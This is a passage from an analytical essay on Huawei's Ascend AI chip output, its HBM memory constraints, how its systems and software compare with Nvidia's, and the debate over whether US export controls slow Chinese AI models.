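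| 910C | Korean stockpile, made to last longer by smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. A third depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of the year.

The wafer figures support the view that memory limits production more than wafer capacity does. If SMIC gets 32 good dies from a wafer for the 950 and nine for the 910C, and packaging ruins one chip in five, Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would need about 17,000 wafers a month. That is about a quarter of the 70,000 that Triolo thinks SMIC can process. Even with poor yields, SMIC could make many more Ascend dies by taking capacity from other customers, but this would not increase the supply of HBM.

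Huawei has partly worked around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In September 2025, SemiAnalysis predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even one million Ascends in 2026. It expected Chinese HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is close to that, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's data. SemiAnalysis got the total wrong because it dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models, and Huawei then built the 950PR around that memory.

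Huawei says it designs the memory for both versions of the 950 itself. Triolo points out that Huawei would still need a DRAM company to make the dies and has not named one. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory resembles LPDDR, a type common in phones, and that CXMT could be the supplier. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT's LPDDR in some of Huawei's Mate 80 phones, so it is good enough for commercial products.

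Epoch AI infers the amount of smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products, and it calls the result highly speculative. Its total of 1.5 million has better support, because it matches the number Huawei expects to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites.

### After the stockpile

In September 2026 Huawei announced that its next chips would arrive sooner than planned. The Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026) noted in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that this brings the 960DT, the version for training, forward by three quarters. The roadmap now extends to a 980 in 2029, according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026).

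The order of the two 960s offers some support for Triolo's view of memory. In the 950 generation, the PR version, which has slower memory, came first. If the suffixes mean the same thing in the next generation, Huawei now expects to have at least some fast memory early in 2027. But a launch date doesn't indicate quantity, and Huawei acknowledged at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand.

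Other reports from that month also describe a shortage. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce. It did not name them, but the 950DT is the version that needs HBM. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre, half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei had postponed global sales of its AI chips.

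This evidence suggests that new capacity had not yet met demand by September, and the price of the 950DT fits Epoch AI's view that memory is the main reason. SMIC could still be expanding quickly, as Triolo claims, because a shortage can exist while production is growing fast.

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce chips with the combined peak speed of 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would not return to about that level until 2028, even though SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

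That forecast leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's published plans that the company would keep using such memory. The 960PR may indicate that Huawei will, in which case its output in 2027 and 2028 could be well above the forecast.

Epoch AI also worked out a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, in which China has far more DRAM capacity than analysts expect and devotes 30% of it to HBM. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year. This would be at least thirteen times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

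## Whether China's chips can train and run frontier models

Counting Huawei's output in H100s assumes that its chips always run at peak speed. In practice, chips sit idle much of the time until data arrives, and how long depends on their memory, the network between them and the software. Analysts who think the export controls work still tend to compare single chips. In *Innovation under Pressure*, Triolo quotes Lennart Heim as telling US officials in early 2026 that China's best chips were about 80% worse than Nvidia's H200. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 is roughly half as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, which trades precision for speed. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the older 910C performed 60% as well as an H100.

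These estimates put Huawei's chips at 20% to 60% of nearly the same baseline, since the H100 and H200 differ mainly in memory. The estimates cover different Ascend chips and mix specifications with measured performance, and Triolo doesn't give the basis of Heim's figure. The spread supports Triolo's complaint that such comparisons mislead, although all of them put Huawei behind.

Triolo would test complete systems instead. Testers would give Huawei's and Nvidia's systems the same model, number format and quality target. For training, they would time how long each system took to reach that target. For running a finished model, they would count the tokens (words or pieces of words) each system handled per second. They would also record the energy and cost per token and the time lost to breakdowns. They would repeat every test on one server, one rack and several racks to see how much speed each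 system lost as it grew. They would hold electricity, budget or the number of racks equal, because otherwise Huawei could win simply by using more chips.

### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's rack

Epoch AI found too few results from real workloads to say how well Huawei's large systems perform, so applying Triolo's test has to start from specifications. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910Cs with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Each Ascend has about a third of a Blackwell's performance, but Huawei uses more than five times as many chips. The CloudMatrix reaches 300 petaflops (300,000 trillion calculations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic, about 1.7 times Nvidia's figure, but it uses 4.1 times as much electricity and fills 16 racks instead of one.

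Dividing Huawei's totals by these ratios gives a rough idea of how it would do under different limits. A score of 1 would be a tie with Nvidia:

| | Whole system | Equal electricity | Equal racks | Equal dies and HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Huawei's system beats Nvidia's only when nothing limits its size, and how much each limit matters depends on what China is short of. Patel and colleagues argue that electricity is not a serious constraint, because China has added the equivalent of the US grid since 2011. But dies and HBM are scarce, and a CloudMatrix needs 768 large dies and 3,072 stacks of HBM, compared with 144 dies and 576 stacks for Nvidia's rack. Triolo's test doesn't hold the number of dies or stacks equal, although a fixed budget would reflect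 some of the scarcity through prices.

This is why better systems don't refute McGuire's argument about total computing power. Even on production assumptions he considers very aggressive, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 comparable racks.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell GPU. At those prices, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much peak computing power from Nvidia, but the same memory bandwidth from either company. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) put the value of DeepSeek's reported order for 160,000 950DTs at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each, which would cut Nvidia's advantage in computing power to 2.7 times. These figures exclude the cost of networking, which Huawei needs more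 of.

The best numbers supporting Triolo's view of systems come from SemiAnalysis, whose data he avoids. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei was a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in linking them together.

### Where more chips make up for weaker ones

Huawei's approach is best suited to inference, or running a finished model, because memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic for this work. Many current models are also mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Spreading the sub-networks over hundreds of chips leaves each chip with less to store and read. The gain depends on software that keeps the heaviest data traffic between neighbouring chips.

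Training is harder to spread across chips than inference. It needs more arithmetic, and the chips must constantly exchange updates, so one slow machine can hold up thousands of others. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that an Nvidia GB300 does about three times as much inference as an Ascend 950DT, but eight to ten times as much training. He also estimates that the two chips use about the same energy per token in inference. That would make the 950DT a large improvement on the 910C, which uses about three times as much.

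These ratios come from an engineering model and still need testing on real systems. Cunningham has written with Triolo and advised him on the 2026 article, so his support for Triolo's view is not independent. His training estimate is more persuasive coming from a collaborator, because it makes Nvidia's lead larger than the chips' specifications suggest.

Bigger networks also bring problems. A CloudMatrix contains 6,912 optical transceivers, the parts that turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a similar system with 256 GPUs in 2022 and dropped it because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei can't connect that many chips to one another at full speed, so traffic between distant chips shares links that may become congested. Huawei hasn't published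 the figures that would show how much this slows the system down.

### CUDA, CANN and HarmonyOS

Nvidia maintains its software advantage because the leading AI companies push its chips to their limits and run into faults and delays, which Nvidia then fixes in CUDA. Software can matter as much as hardware, since the choice of inference program alone can change the same chip's speed more than tenfold.

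Developers are also reluctant to leave CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. In *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, Triolo described setting up CUDA at home to run a DeepSeek model on his own Nvidia card. He said that people who had spent years learning such a system would resist moving to one whose weaknesses they didn't know. Chinese developers had told Shao that they wouldn't leave CUDA if they had a choice.

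Triolo's opinion of Huawei's software has improved. In 2024 he thought the company was struggling with it. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, companies that ran AI services on Ascend told him privately that the chips were hard to work with and that they couldn't offer as good a service on them as on Nvidia's. By mid-2026 he thought this gap was closing. Huawei was making CANN more compatible with CUDA, and developers including DeepSeek and Zhipu were helping to improve both CANN and MindSpore, Huawei's framework for building models. DeepSeek's help is especially valuable because its engineers can program chips directly, without a layer like CUDA.

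He still said that developers "don't really want to" switch, and he expected Chinese companies to use CANN mainly for inference and CUDA for some of their training. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA but thinks it could catch up if Chinese developers give Huawei the kind of feedback Nvidia gets. The two assessments are fairly close. Triolo describes the direction of change and admits that it is hard to say how far Huawei has got.

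Triolo's main reason for optimism is HarmonyOS, the operating system Huawei built after U.S. restrictions cut its phones off from Google's services in 2019. In *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, he presented it as proof that Huawei could create a software ecosystem from nothing, but warned that Nvidia's was far more entrenched. In 2026 he added that winning over developers had been slow and that AI was harder because training and inference make different demands. Shao objected that HarmonyOS was still far from dominant.

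The comparison is good evidence that Huawei can write software, but weaker evidence that other companies will adopt it. Huawei could put HarmonyOS on its own phones regardless of what other companies preferred. Xiaomi, which sells phones abroad, has good reason to stay with Android, and an AI company that can get Nvidia chips has a similar reason to stay with CUDA.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

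A company that says it trained a model on Huawei's Ascend chips may have used them only for post-training and done the pre-training on Nvidia's chips. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training then makes the model more useful. Much of post-training consists of generating answers and scoring them, so its demands on hardware are similar to those of inference.

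China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, said in September 2024 that it had trained two language models entirely on Chinese chips, one of them with a trillion parameters. Triolo noted at the time that it was unclear which processors the company had used, how large the cluster was or how long the training took. In January 2026 China Telecom and Zhipu both said they had trained models using only Huawei's technology, and they named Ascend, MindSpore and CANN. Triolo considers this significant but points out that both companies have state backing and want more of it.

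DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend, but it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, so it went back to Nvidia. When it released a preview of V4 in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Ascend. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training, but Huawei's announcement didn't specify which stage. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Cunningham calculates that this would be enough for DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, but finds no proof that the company pre-trained V4 on Ascend.

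Meituan, a food delivery company, has provided the best evidence of pre-training. In June 2026 it said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. It disclosed that the model learned from over 35 trillion tokens and uses about 48 billion parameters for each one. A standard approximation puts the work at six calculations per active parameter per token:

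6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ calculations

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 chips could do this in about 33 days. Meituan says it never had to restore an earlier version of the model after a failure, but it hasn't disclosed how long the run took, how efficiently it used the chips or how often they failed. LongCat scores below the leading models on benchmarks.

Meituan didn't name the chips either. It said they had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, which rules out the 910C and 950 and points to Huawei's 910B or something similar. If they were 910Bs, many of their dies probably came from TSMC. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that every 910B and 910C that the US government, the teardown firm TechInsights and others had acquired contained TSMC dies. The run is therefore good evidence that Huawei's designs and Meituan's engineers are capable, but little evidence about SMIC's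 ability to make the chips.

A frontier model would take more computing. Cunningham uses the example of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and assumes it was trained on as much text as LongCat. In that case, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to pre-train it, or as many as 146 if things went badly. The same number of GB300s would need about five days. Experiments and post-training add much more work, so he thinks the whole project would occupy 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year. That is between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China could probably support a project of this size, but not many at once.

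### What Chinese companies buy

Chinese AI companies have generally bought Nvidia's chips when they could. Triolo thought ByteDance's reported $5.7 billion order for Ascends was implausible because the company would not commit to chips with uncertain delivery dates. In mid-2026 he said that Beijing was allowing about ten companies to buy H200s, and he expected purchases of perhaps 200,000 to be approved.

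The demand extends to much weaker products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a graphics card for workstations, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source said that Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Buyers who expect rationing may order more than they need, so the total is probably higher than real demand. Even so, the companies appear willing to build on workstation cards to stay with Nvidia.

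Renting gave Chinese companies access to better chips. Tencent, for example, could use Blackwell GPUs in a Japanese data centre. DeepSeek preferred to own its hardware so it could tune it. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule to restrict such remote access, as Haslam (2026) reported in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. Ten days later, The Korea Daily's *Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported that cloud companies were blocking all rentals to Chinese customers.

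TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reported on 3 December that all three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia's chips and may redirect up to half of that. Huawei is likely to remain its largest Chinese supplier. Alibaba is relying more on its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance will put more money into its own processors and also buy from Huawei and Cambricon. In June, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (Chen, 2026) had described a reported ByteDance plan to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar.

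The companies have not settled how much to buy, and Chinese production capacity may limit their purchases. The timing fits Triolo's argument that the controls create customers for Chinese chips. It also suggests that these customers preferred Nvidia's chips until Washington made them harder to get.

### The gap in models

Chinese models are much closer to the American frontier than Chinese chips are. In mid-2026 Triolo put the gap in models at two or three months, pointing out that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Fable on some benchmarks. He acknowledged that the estimate depends on the benchmarks.

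Frontier training runs are growing 4.2-fold a year, so a three-month lag would correspond to a gap of about 1.4-fold (4.2^(1/4)) in computing power if nothing else affected quality. That is far smaller than Nvidia's roughly 25-fold lead over Huawei in output. Chinese developers must therefore be getting chips elsewhere, using them more efficiently or concentrating them on a few important models, and they are probably doing all three. Kimi K3, for instance, uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the computing power needed to train it.

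Triolo argues that Washington's real aim was to slow China's frontier models, and that a delay of a few months hardly justifies the downsides of the controls. He accepts that the controls have held back Chinese chips and that more computing power still produces better models. But he thinks many users don't need the best model, and he notes that American companies are adopting Chinese models.

McGuire thinks computing power is the one important advantage the United States has left in AI. He points out that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, and he argues that selling China large numbers of H200s would help its developers close the remaining gap. He thinks Chinese models would be even better without the controls. Cunningham observes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia's chips for their most important training runs, which supports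 McGuire's view.

The new limits on renting should help distinguish between the two explanations. If Chinese models stay only a few months behind while their developers depend increasingly on Ascend, Triolo's case becomes much stronger. If the gap widens, foreign chips probably mattered more than he allows. Any effect will take time to appear, because developers can keep using the Nvidia chips they already own.
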